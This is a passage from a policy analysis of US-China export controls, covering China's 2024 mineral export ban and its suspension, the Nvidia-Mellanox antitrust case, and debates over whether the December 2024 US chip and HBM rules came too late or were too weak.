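The ban had a clearer effect on germanium. Tolcin attributes the 67% drop in germanium metal imports to the ban. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, probably because buyers were stocking up before possible tariffs on Canadian goods, but total germanium imports still fell by a quarter, from 32,000 to 24,000 kilograms. Kumar and Kotasthane think consumption probably held up because companies had bought extra metal in 2023 and 2024. This is hard to check because the USGS has not published annual consumption figures for germanium since 2021.

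The ban cannot explain the whole increase in the germanium price, which rose from $3,150 a kilogram in January 2025 to $5,380 in October. China had required licenses for germanium exports to every country since August 2023. Its total germanium exports fell from 18,787 kilograms in the first nine months of 2024 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025. That drop of about 11,300 kilograms is larger than the roughly 7,200 that the United States bought from China in an average year from 2021 to 2024, so China must have sold less to other countries too.

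Antimony prices also rose before the ban. Reuters, citing the price agency Argus, reported that the price of antimony trioxide in Rotterdam had more than tripled between the start of 2024 and late November. China had begun requiring export licenses for antimony that September.

In November 2024, the USGS estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could cost the United States $3.4 billion in GDP, according to Kumar and Kotasthane. The estimate is much larger than the import bill because a shortage can stop production of goods worth far more than the metal in them. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because China kept selling to countries that could supply American buyers.

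### Supplies through other countries

Production figures suggest that Chinese gallium kept reaching the United States. Outside China, only Japan and Russia produced primary gallium in 2025, about 9,000 kilograms in total. Even if American buyers had bought all of it, the other 16,000 kilograms they imported would have had to come from recycling, foreign stockpiles or China by way of another country. The figures don't show how much came from each.

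The evidence of rerouting is more direct for antimony. Reuters found in US customs records that the United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and both became leading buyers of Chinese antimony at the same time, according to Chinese customs data. This is strong evidence of rerouting, though trade statistics cannot trace an individual shipment from a Chinese smelter to an American factory.

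The evidence for germanium is weaker. Belgium and Germany each received 26% of China's germanium exports in the first nine months of 2025, and both had long been large suppliers to the United States. But both countries also process or recycle germanium themselves, so what they sold to American customers may not have come from China.

China treated unauthorized shipments as smuggling and announced a campaign against them in May 2025. American buyers still had an advantage that Huawei lacked when it looked for HBM, because a dealer can mix or refine antimony and gallium until their origin is hard to establish. A memory stack is a finished product, and a teardown can identify its maker.

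### A ban on one country that applied everywhere

China's earlier mineral controls had required licenses for exports to all countries, but the December notice singled out the United States and banned most sales to it. Thomson Reuters noted that the notice's broad ban on re-exports was also new in Chinese export rules, and took it as a sign that China was ready to escalate.

The provision on third countries resembles the American rule that goods of US origin stay under US law wherever they are. It is narrower than the US foreign direct product rules, which can also apply because of the equipment used in production. Under the Chinese notice, a Malaysian refiner that purified Japanese gallium with Chinese equipment could still sell it to an American company.

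The notice is also much less precise than the American rules. Suppose a Canadian company buys low-purity gallium from China, refines it and sells it to a wafer maker in New York. The notice covers items "originally produced" in China, but does not define how much processing would make the gallium Canadian and has no equivalent of the American de minimis threshold. China would have trouble collecting a fine in Canada, but it could refuse to license further sales to the refiner, which has few other places to buy primary gallium.

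### The Nvidia investigation

Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, whose equipment connects thousands of processors so they can work on one task. China's regulator attached seven conditions to its approval in April 2020 and kept two secret. The five public conditions cover bundling, supply, compatibility with other companies' products, open-source software and the protection of information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026). Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

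On September 15, 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the antitrust law and the terms of the approval. According to Nvidia's quarterly report from May 2026, the regulator considered it unfair discrimination to offer Chinese customers less powerful products, as US export controls had required the company to do.

If that account is accurate, Nvidia could not comply with both governments. For example, if a German company and a Chinese company both wanted H100 chips in 2023, Nvidia could sell them to the German company but needed a US license to sell them to the Chinese one, so it offered the Chinese company a slower chip. American law required this difference in treatment, but the Chinese regulator counted it as a violation. The case let China punish an American company under existing Chinese law for obeying US export controls.

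The regulator announced its finding while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid. The timing suggests a political purpose, but it does not show whether Nvidia met the other conditions.

Under the November 2025 trade deal, China was to end its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including the antitrust cases, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Six months later, Nvidia still listed its case as a risk. The regulator had not announced final findings by early December 2026, according to the syndicated report *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). Nvidia had been able to apply since April to have the merger conditions lifted, but they remain binding until the regulator lifts them. Nvidia warns that a finding against it could lead to fines and restrictions on its networking business.

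A congressional investigation has since drawn attention to the conditions. The House Select Committee on the CCP released the transcript of sworn testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's chief lawyer (*Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). *Nvidia's secret deal with China* (Primack, 2026) reports that Teter disclosed a secret promise by Nvidia to China to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel instead of moving them to the United States. Teter said the promise made no difference to export controls, but could not explain why China had wanted it.

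The supply conditions may have mattered more. Primack, drawing partly on CBS News, reports that Chinese companies bought Nvidia's less powerful chips and used Mellanox equipment to get more out of them. He thinks this helped DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI model surprised the industry in early 2025. This is plausible, since better connections let a company make up for slower chips by using more of them, but the effect is hard to separate from that of DeepSeek's own engineering.

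The industry associations' advice has also moved closer to official policy. Nvidia reports that the Chinese government has discouraged customers from buying its data-center products, even those designed to comply with US controls, and has encouraged them to buy from Chinese competitors. In February 2026 the United States began to license small shipments of the H200, but by late May Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. There is little evidence that the associations' statements changed what companies bought. Chinese customers had good reasons to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and US controls soon cut off much of the supply.

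### A signal, or the first use of a stronger weapon?

The retaliation can be read as a limited signal that China would answer each American control with one of its own. It had done so in October 2023, when it announced export licenses for graphite three days after the United States tightened its chip rules. In December 2024 it chose materials that it already controlled, in markets that were small compared with US-China trade, and did not restrict rare earths. The words "in principle" also allowed officials to make exceptions.

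On the other reading, China was trying out a method it later used with much greater force. On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. Many electric motors use these magnets, including small ones throughout ordinary cars. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week in May.

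Rare earths gave China more power than gallium had, partly because the licenses applied to every country. During the gallium ban, American buyers could turn to suppliers in Canada or Japan that still received Chinese metal. The rare-earth controls required a Japanese magnet maker to get Chinese approval for its own supplies, which left it less to spare for American customers. China also had a near monopoly on refining the heavier rare earths and made most of the world's magnets.

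On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS released its affiliates rule, China announced controls much closer to the American model. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export certain magnets and other rare-earth products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The rules also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, as the US foreign direct product rules cover products made abroad with American technology. China planned case-by-case reviews of sales for making advanced chips, including logic chips of 14 nanometers or less.

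This time the United States made concessions. In the November deal, it suspended the affiliates rule for a year and lowered tariffs, while China suspended its October controls on rare earths. The deal also covered soybeans, shipping and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, so it is impossible to say exactly which concessions China won with the rare earth controls. But China had kept its gallium ban in force for nearly a year without winning anything comparable. BIS had tightened its memory controls in January 2025, six weeks after the ban.

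The effects of the December ban fit the first reading better, since it raised prices and caused some inconvenience but no shortage that stopped an American industry. Its legal design, however, supports the second. China had also prepared before the American package appeared, with new dual-use regulations that took effect on December 1, 2024, and let it pursue foreign re-exporters. It was probably building up a set of export controls for general use, and the December package gave it an occasion to use some of them. The earlier regulations don't prove that officials had already planned the rare-earth controls, which China imposed in response to tariffs and a later American rule.

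Even China's leverage over rare earths has not led the US to reverse the December 2024 controls, and China does not appear to have won the relief on HBM that it sought in 2025.

### What remains of the mineral ban

In November 2025 the Commerce Ministry suspended only the second provision of its notice, which covered minerals and graphite. The suspension was to run from November 9, 2025 to November 27, 2026, according to ChemRadar. The ban on dual-use exports to US military users or for military uses stayed in force.

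A company in St. George, Utah, makes germanium wafers, mostly for satellite solar cells. Since the suspension, it has been able to buy Chinese germanium for commercial satellites if the exporter has a Chinese license, but it still has to get germanium for military satellites elsewhere. The company may not always know when it buys germanium which kind of satellite its wafers will go into, so a cautious Chinese exporter may prefer not to sell to it.

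The White House said China would issue general licenses for gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite and rare earths, and called this the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. That overstated the change because, as Kumar and Kotasthane point out, exports of gallium and germanium still require licenses, so Chinese officials can slow or refuse them without reviving the ban. The USGS's February 2026 report still covered 14 minerals subject to Chinese restrictions on exports to the United States.

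On November 24, 2026, three days before the suspension was due to end, the ministry extended it by two months, to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping had met the week before. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

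The two-month extension is also short enough to keep up the pressure. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) thought it roughly matched the timing of the trade truce. The American suspension of the affiliates rule ends on January 10, 2027, which gives China 17 days to see what Washington does before its own suspension ends. Unless the ministry extends the suspension again, the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials will return on January 28.

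## Whether the rules came too late and were too weak

Some critics of the December 2024 package accept the design of the rules but say that China had already bought what it needed before they applied. Others say the rules left so much trade legal that they would have been too weak whenever they took effect. BIS could have addressed the first complaint by acting sooner, but the second only by banning sales that it chose to allow.

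### The argument that the rules came too late

Gregory Allen made this argument for CSIS in December 2024. He prefers controls that are "speedy, simple, and frequently updated" to "an exquisitely complex well-defined policy that comes too late", and he pointed out that the Biden administration had managed only one large update a year. The argument has three premises:

1. Chinese companies learned what Washington was planning months before the rules applied.
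2. They used those months to buy what the rules would cover.
3. They bought enough to get by until the control no longer mattered, for example because Chinese suppliers had caught up.

The first premise is true, and the dates are fairly clear.

| Date | What became public | What Chinese buyers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2024 | American commentators call HBM and packaging equipment a logical next target | CXMT reportedly starts buying equipment for making HBM |
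| July 2024 | Press reports say that Washington may extend its rules to Tokyo Electron and ASML and, late in the month, that it will probably restrict HBM | Buy HBM freely; large-scale stockpiling is under way by early August |
| September 6, 2024 | The Netherlands announces a license requirement for two older immersion machines | Apply for a Dutch license |
| October 2024 | Two leaders of the House Select Committee on China name SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En Qingdao in a letter to the Commerce Department | All three can still buy many American tools without a license |
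| December 2, 2024 | BIS releases the package | Unlisted companies have until December 31 to buy HBM and most newly controlled tools |

Anyone who read the news in late July therefore had five months to buy HBM. Chinese companies also had experience buying ahead of restrictions. Huawei built up several years' supply of American chips before the United States tightened its restrictions in 2020. According to Fortune (2024), SMIC made the processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone with American machines it had obtained before the October 2022 controls. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese firms hurried to buy ASML's better immersion machines in 2023, before a Dutch license rule took effect that September. The economist Sander Tordoir, quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), also described a buying spree ahead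 of the restrictions.

### Did the warning lead China to buy more tools?

The rules on memory came too late and were too weak, since about 7 million HBM stacks reached China in the last four weeks before they took effect. The evidence that the same is true of the rules on chipmaking tools is much weaker.

| Year | Spending on chipmaking equipment in mainland China | China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold | NXT:1980i machines delivered to China |
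|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | 26% | – |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | 45% | – |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 70% | About 90 |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | – | About 89 |

The spending figures come from the trade association SEMI and include Chinese-made tools, so imports were somewhat lower. The shares come from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The last column gives an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), reported in WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), for ASML's most common immersion model in China. WinFuture notes that nobody can check the CTS numbers against ASML's published accounts.

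Chinese spending on chipmaking tools grew by three quarters in two years, but much of that growth came before the leaks of July 2024. Fabs order lithography machines many months before delivery, so the machines that arrived in early 2024 had been ordered well before the leaks. Some of the buying was also for ordinary expansion. CXMT nearly tripled its capacity in two years, so it was using machines, not just storing them.

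Chinese companies' spending fell by less than 1% in 2025, and China received almost as many NXT:1980i machines as in 2024. Spending should have dropped more if the companies had mainly been trying to beat the December deadline. The machines had needed a Dutch license since September 2024, so either the Dutch government approved many licenses or the CTS estimate is too high. If the estimate is roughly right, about half of the two-year total arrived after the December rules, which counts against the claim that the rules came too late.

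ASML's sales to China dropped in 2026. China accounted for 33% of ASML's system sales in 2025, according to WinFuture, but TrendForce put its share at 14% in September 2026. The Straits Times similarly reports 16% of net sales for the first half of the year. ASML's total sales would have had to more than double for its sales to China to hold steady. The drop might mean that Chinese fabs had bought enough for a while, or that Dutch licenses had become harder to get.

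The evidence of buying ahead of the rules is better for the fabs that BIS was about to list. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En Qingdao were each among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee also found that Lam Research's sales to companies on a US restricted list by February 2025, including those listed after the sale, rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, while its sales to companies already listed at the time of sale fell by about $900 million. The committee suspects that new companies had replaced the restricted ones as buyers.

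The $3.7 billion calls for some caution because the committee counts a company as restricted even if it is only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, as CXMT is. An unknown part of Lam's increase may therefore have gone to a company that BIS never put on the Entity List.

### How long the stock will last

The claim that Chinese companies have a three-year buffer comes from Financial Times reporting by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu in September 2026, which TNW relayed. It covers only ASML machines held by the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, not those held by SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors. The buffer is measured in years of expansion, so the supply of machines will last longer if the two companies grow more slowly.

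The CTS count is broader. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported that 270 of the machines are NXT:1980i models, which could make 7-nanometer chips. China also has 28 better machines, 22 of them NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i. The figure of 343 counts deliveries since 2012, and WinFuture says it is unclear how many of the more capable machines still run. *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous industry essay (@lithos_graphein, 2026), puts the number of advanced machines in operation at about 350, which would mean that almost none have been retired.

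The third premise holds only if Chinese lithography machines are ready before this stock becomes inadequate. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* compares China's planned output of five immersion machines in 2026 with about 130 a year at ASML. Even if China also makes the 20 planned for 2027, it will have made 25 machines in two years, compared with the 179 it imported in the previous two. Low and colleagues' starting estimate for commercial-scale production is the mid-2030s. A three-year buffer starting in September 2026 would run out in 2029, around five years before that.

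A machine also needs parts and maintenance. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, say that immersion machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it at the fab. For 343 machines, that would be nearly 700 visits a year. There seems to be no public estimate of China's stock of spare parts, and the best evidence is indirect. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC and other fabs have been improving their installed ASML machines with reverse-engineered and grey-market components. Fabs can evidently get some parts without ASML, but they probably wouldn't do so if official suppliers provided everything they wanted.

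The stockpiled tools delay the effect of the controls mainly because companies in allied countries still service them. The package left that servicing legal, so the criticism here is that the rules were too weak rather than too late.

### The argument that the rules were too weak

Fedasiuk and Torres call the December 2024 controls "meaningful speed bumps" that were not enough to slow Huawei's ambition. Their case, which the House Select Committee largely shares, can also be put as three premises:

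1. The government knew where the gaps were.
2. Chinese fabs used them on a scale that mattered.
3. A stricter rule was available and would have worked.

The first premise is hard to dispute. SMIC was selling 7-nanometer chips by July 2022 without any extreme ultraviolet machines. When the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed on lithography limits in early 2023, SemiAnalysis pointed out that nobody had said how old a machine the limits would cover. The term "DUV" (deep ultraviolet) applied to everything from a 1988 Nikon machine with a resolution of 500 nanometers to a 2022 ASML model with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometers. SemiAnalysis also argued, in a passage that CSIS quotes, that SMIC was ordering tools for "28nm" production and using them to make 7-nanometer chips. Allen read the eight new red flags in the December rule as a sign that officials found this claim at least partly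 credible.

The best evidence on the second premise comes from ASML's Chinese orders, which shifted from the models covered by a countrywide control to the best one it left out. The Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion models in late 2023. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i then fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which was still legal for most Chinese buyers, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

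BIS also approved a good deal of trade with a company it had listed. The committee obtained the records of two toolmakers that applied for licenses to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and late 2024:

| | First toolmaker | Second toolmaker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 196 | 66 | 262 |
| Approved | 110 | 39 | 149 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 | 45 |
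| Still pending | 32 | 9 | 41 |

BIS approved 57% of the applications and denied 10%. The committee itself thinks the licenses were very likely not for advanced tools, so these numbers are less damning than they look. But many tools for older chips can also be used on a 7-nanometer line. The December package largely closed this gap with a stricter review policy for SMIC, four years after SMIC was listed.

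### What the critics wanted instead

Fedasiuk and Torres propose basing controls on what a lithography machine can do instead of what the buyer says it is for, applying a presumption of denial to all of China, and ending the servicing of capable machines already there. The House Select Committee wants to go further by placing every tool that can process 300-millimeter wafers under countrywide control, along with other key tools and their components. It would also extend American law to allied toolmakers if their governments did not follow.

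Fedasiuk and Torres's first proposal adds less than they suggest. BIS already defines lithography machines by wavelength, resolution and overlay, and the NXT:1980i already falls under 3B993 on those measures. (CTS gives its overlay error as 2.5 nanometers, above the limit of 2.4, but that figure is for overlay between two different machines. The US limit applies to overlay on a single machine, where the model's error is smaller.) An unlisted fab can buy the machine because 3B993 requires a US license only for certain buyers and uses. Most of the proposals' effect would come from the countrywide presumption of denial.

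Would it have reduced China's output of AI chips? Fedasiuk and Torres offer a calculation that can be used to test this:

1. ASML sold 129 immersion machines in 2024, and 70% of them, or about 90, went to China.
2. At 275 wafers an hour without a break, one machine can make 2.4 million exposures a year, so 90 can make about 216 million.
3. A 7-nanometer chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the fab has to repeat about a dozen of them two to four times. That comes to between 92 and 116 exposures per wafer.
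4. The 90 machines could therefore process roughly 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers a year.

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate several million wafers a year, presumably because simpler machines can handle many of the steps. Both figures are upper limits, since machines stop for maintenance and adjustment. Still, the lower figure of 1.9 million wafers a year is almost 160,000 a month, about 3.5 times the 45,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to make at the end of 2025.

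Huawei's needs are smaller still. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a target of 1.6 million processor dies for 2026. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C. Even if only one in five worked, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers a year, or a little over 8,000 a month.

Fedasiuk and Torres take this surplus as proof of how dangerous the imports are. The surplus also suggests that lithography was not what limited Huawei in 2025 and 2026. If one year's purchases could cover SMIC's entire advanced output several times over, most of the machines were making memory and older chips, and a ban in December 2024 would have had little immediate effect on AI processors. A ban would matter more for the late 2020s, when SMIC wants to expand and its oldest machines wear out. It would have affected CXMT's and YMTC's expansion sooner, because both depend on the same machines.

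A stricter rule would nonetheless make the most sense for lithography. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports, from interviews with industry executives, that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC have replaced foreign tools with Chinese ones for etching, deposition, measurement and polishing, but not for lithography. A countrywide ban on etchers in 2026 would push Chinese fabs toward tools they have already begun to use, while a ban on immersion lithography machines would leave them with very few alternatives.

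### How officials defended the package

Biden officials gave three main reasons for not going further.

One argument was that export controls need allies' cooperation. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the Reagan National Defense Forum on December 7, 2024, "I have to make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, South Korea or Europe. Officials also told CSIS that the new controls on tools for multipatterning would be most effective once allies adopted them too.

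The need for allied consent is a good argument for the delay on chipmaking tools, since allied companies make many of the best ones, but a weak argument for the delay on memory. BIS applied its HBM control to Samsung and SK Hynix through an existing foreign direct product rule, without waiting for South Korea to adopt its own control. It could presumably have done so in August, when the stockpiling began. The need for allied consent also doesn't explain why BIS gave exporters another four weeks after announcing the rule.

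Allen accepts that consultation has value but calls delay "a policy decision, and not always the right one". His criticism is fair, though officials had to get four departments to agree.

Officials also wanted to leave older chips alone. The committee's 300-millimeter test would not separate older from advanced production, because nearly every modern fab uses wafers of that size, including those that make only 28-nanometer chips. The committee acknowledges this and regards China's growing share of older chips as a threat in itself, so it disagrees with BIS about the goal as well as the method.

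The third reason was the cost to American companies. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA expected the latest restrictions to cost them about 8% of their Chinese sales, and a countrywide ban on most tools would have cost them far more. Staff of the House Select Committee on the CCP found statements by toolmakers that weaken this defense. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that if China were shut out, "The fabs would be built somewhere else." KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said lost investment in China "doesn't matter that much" because customers would move the investment elsewhere.

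Both were reassuring investors, which is a reason to discount their claim. The claim is also true only of factories that the market would pay for anyway. Some Chinese fabs exist because the state finances them, and if those fabs were not built, nobody would build replacements in Texas or Dresden.

### The view that the rules already went too far

Much of the industry disagrees with these critics and thinks US export controls are too strict. Nvidia has consistently opposed them, and its chief lawyer, Tim Teter, warned in 2023 that they risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". American toolmakers object that their Dutch and Japanese competitors face looser rules.

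The committee's data partly support the toolmakers. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to entities that were restricted at the time fell by 56%, to $786 million, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. But this is an argument for equal treatment, which governments could achieve either by tightening the allies' rules or by loosening America's. The 56% drop also suggests that listing a company restricts its purchases from suppliers bound by the list.

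Nvidia's interests are more mixed than its public position suggests. As Allen pointed out, the memory control hurt its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia could still sell its H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, with HBM attached. Analysts interviewed by Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, saw further American restrictions as a greater danger to ASML than Chinese lithography machines.

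The industry's best argument is that controls speed up Chinese toolmaking, but this applies much more to the controls as a whole than to this package. The committee replies that China had already made chipmaking tools a top priority in 2015, with a target of producing its own immersion lithography machines by 2025, and that its toolmakers may not be able to absorb more state money than they already get.

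### Enforcement

A rule that depends on what the seller knows about the buyer needs someone to check that sellers comply. CSIS describes BIS as having a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. BIS's budget in fiscal 2024 was $191 million, about half a percent of the $38 billion that China spent with the five big toolmakers that year. In October 2025 the House Select Committee was still asking Congress for more enforcement staff, better computer systems, and rewards for whistleblowers.

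Few penalties have involved equipment for listed Chinese fabs. The main one is Applied Materials' February 2026 settlement of about $252 million over shipments to SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022. Exyte was fined only $1.5 million the month before. As of December 2024, BIS's largest administrative penalty was the $300 million Seagate paid in 2023 for selling disk drives to Huawei.

BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty for selling tools in breach of the December 2024 rules. This is weak evidence that companies are obeying them, because a penalty can come years after a violation. In the Applied Materials case, the settlement came three years and seven months after the last shipment. At that pace, a toolmaker that broke the new rules on their first day would settle in the summer of 2028.

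The size of the penalties matters as well as the delay. A toolmaker with a gross margin of 45% would gain $45 million by selling a listed fab $100 million of machines without a license. The maximum civil penalty, twice the value of the sale, would be $200 million. If that penalty were the only risk, the sale would be profitable on average as long as the chance of getting caught was below 22.5%. Criminal charges and the loss of export privileges make the real risk larger, at least for a big American company, but a small dealer in Singapore or Shenzhen has less to lose.

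The critics' case for countrywide rules is most persuasive on enforcement. When a machine needs a license for every buyer in China, an investigator only has to show that the seller knew the machine was going there. Under the current rules for 3B993 tools, the investigator may also have to prove what the seller knew about the work done inside a factory. Fedasiuk and Torres concede that a buyer could still smuggle in a machine as components, but assembling a lithography machine from parts is far harder than buying one.

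### SMIC's advanced production in 2025 and 2026

SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity or its yields, so outsiders have to estimate them.

| Source | Date | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | December 2024 | 7-nanometer output in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month; SMIC had once expected hundreds of thousands | Not explained |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Capacity for about 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 | Industry forecast |
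| House Select Committee on the CCP | October 2025 | "Limited expansion" of advanced logic since 2020 | Toolmakers' records, company data and public sources |
| Fedasiuk and Torres | April 2026 | Enough immersion machines for several million 7-nanometer wafers a year; 5-nanometer yields as low as 20% | Machine counts and rated speeds for capacity; published estimates for yield |

The first two rows aren't strictly comparable, because one measures capacity and the other output. If both are roughly right, though, SMIC still expanded its advanced production lines a good deal in the first year of the new rules.

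Fedasiuk and Torres also report that SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's. The low yield and high cost both come from multipatterning. At a 20% yield, SMIC has to process four times as many wafers as a factory with an 80% yield to get the same number of working chips.

These problems are good evidence that export controls have worked, but they result mostly from controls that predate the December package. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines because the Netherlands has refused to license them since 2019. Its difficulty in scaling up dates from the 2020 listing and the 2022 controls, and CSIS was already describing it when the December package came out. Alan Estevez, a former head of BIS, had claimed that the earlier controls would shut down China's advanced production altogether. They didn't, which is one reason critics doubt official assurances about the later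 ones.

The December package made the license policy for SMIC much stricter, covered more foreign-made tools and listed a few more of its affiliates. These changes should make each new production line slower and more expensive to equip. Nobody has yet isolated that effect, and lines that started up in 2025 would mostly contain machines ordered before the package.

### China's output with no package, or an earlier one

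To judge the package fairly, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

Without the package, the biggest difference would have been in memory, because Huawei could have kept buying HBM from Samsung. SMIC was already on the Entity List and would probably have made about as many wafers in 2025 as it did, perhaps with a few more American machines under license. The fabs linked to Huawei would have gained more than SMIC, because SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Si'En Qingdao could have kept ordering many American tools for new factories without a license. The package's effect on processors should therefore appear in those factories first, and not before 2026 or 2027.

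An earlier package would have helped most where China could buy quickly. If the HBM control had taken effect the day BIS announced it, China would have had up to 7 million fewer stacks, more than half of its stockpile. If BIS had listed the three fabs at the end of 2023, Lam and the other American toolmakers would have needed licenses for the machines they sold to those fabs in 2024.

For lithography, an earlier rule would have mattered only if it had also been stricter. By the CTS estimates, a complete ban on immersion machines from January 2024 would have left China with about 164 of them instead of 343. The same ban from January 2025 would have left it with about 254, so waiting a year would have halved the ban's effect. But if BIS had issued the actual December 2024 package a year earlier, with the same exemption for the Netherlands, ASML could still have shipped, without a US license,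 nearly all of the 179 machines that a complete ban would have blocked.
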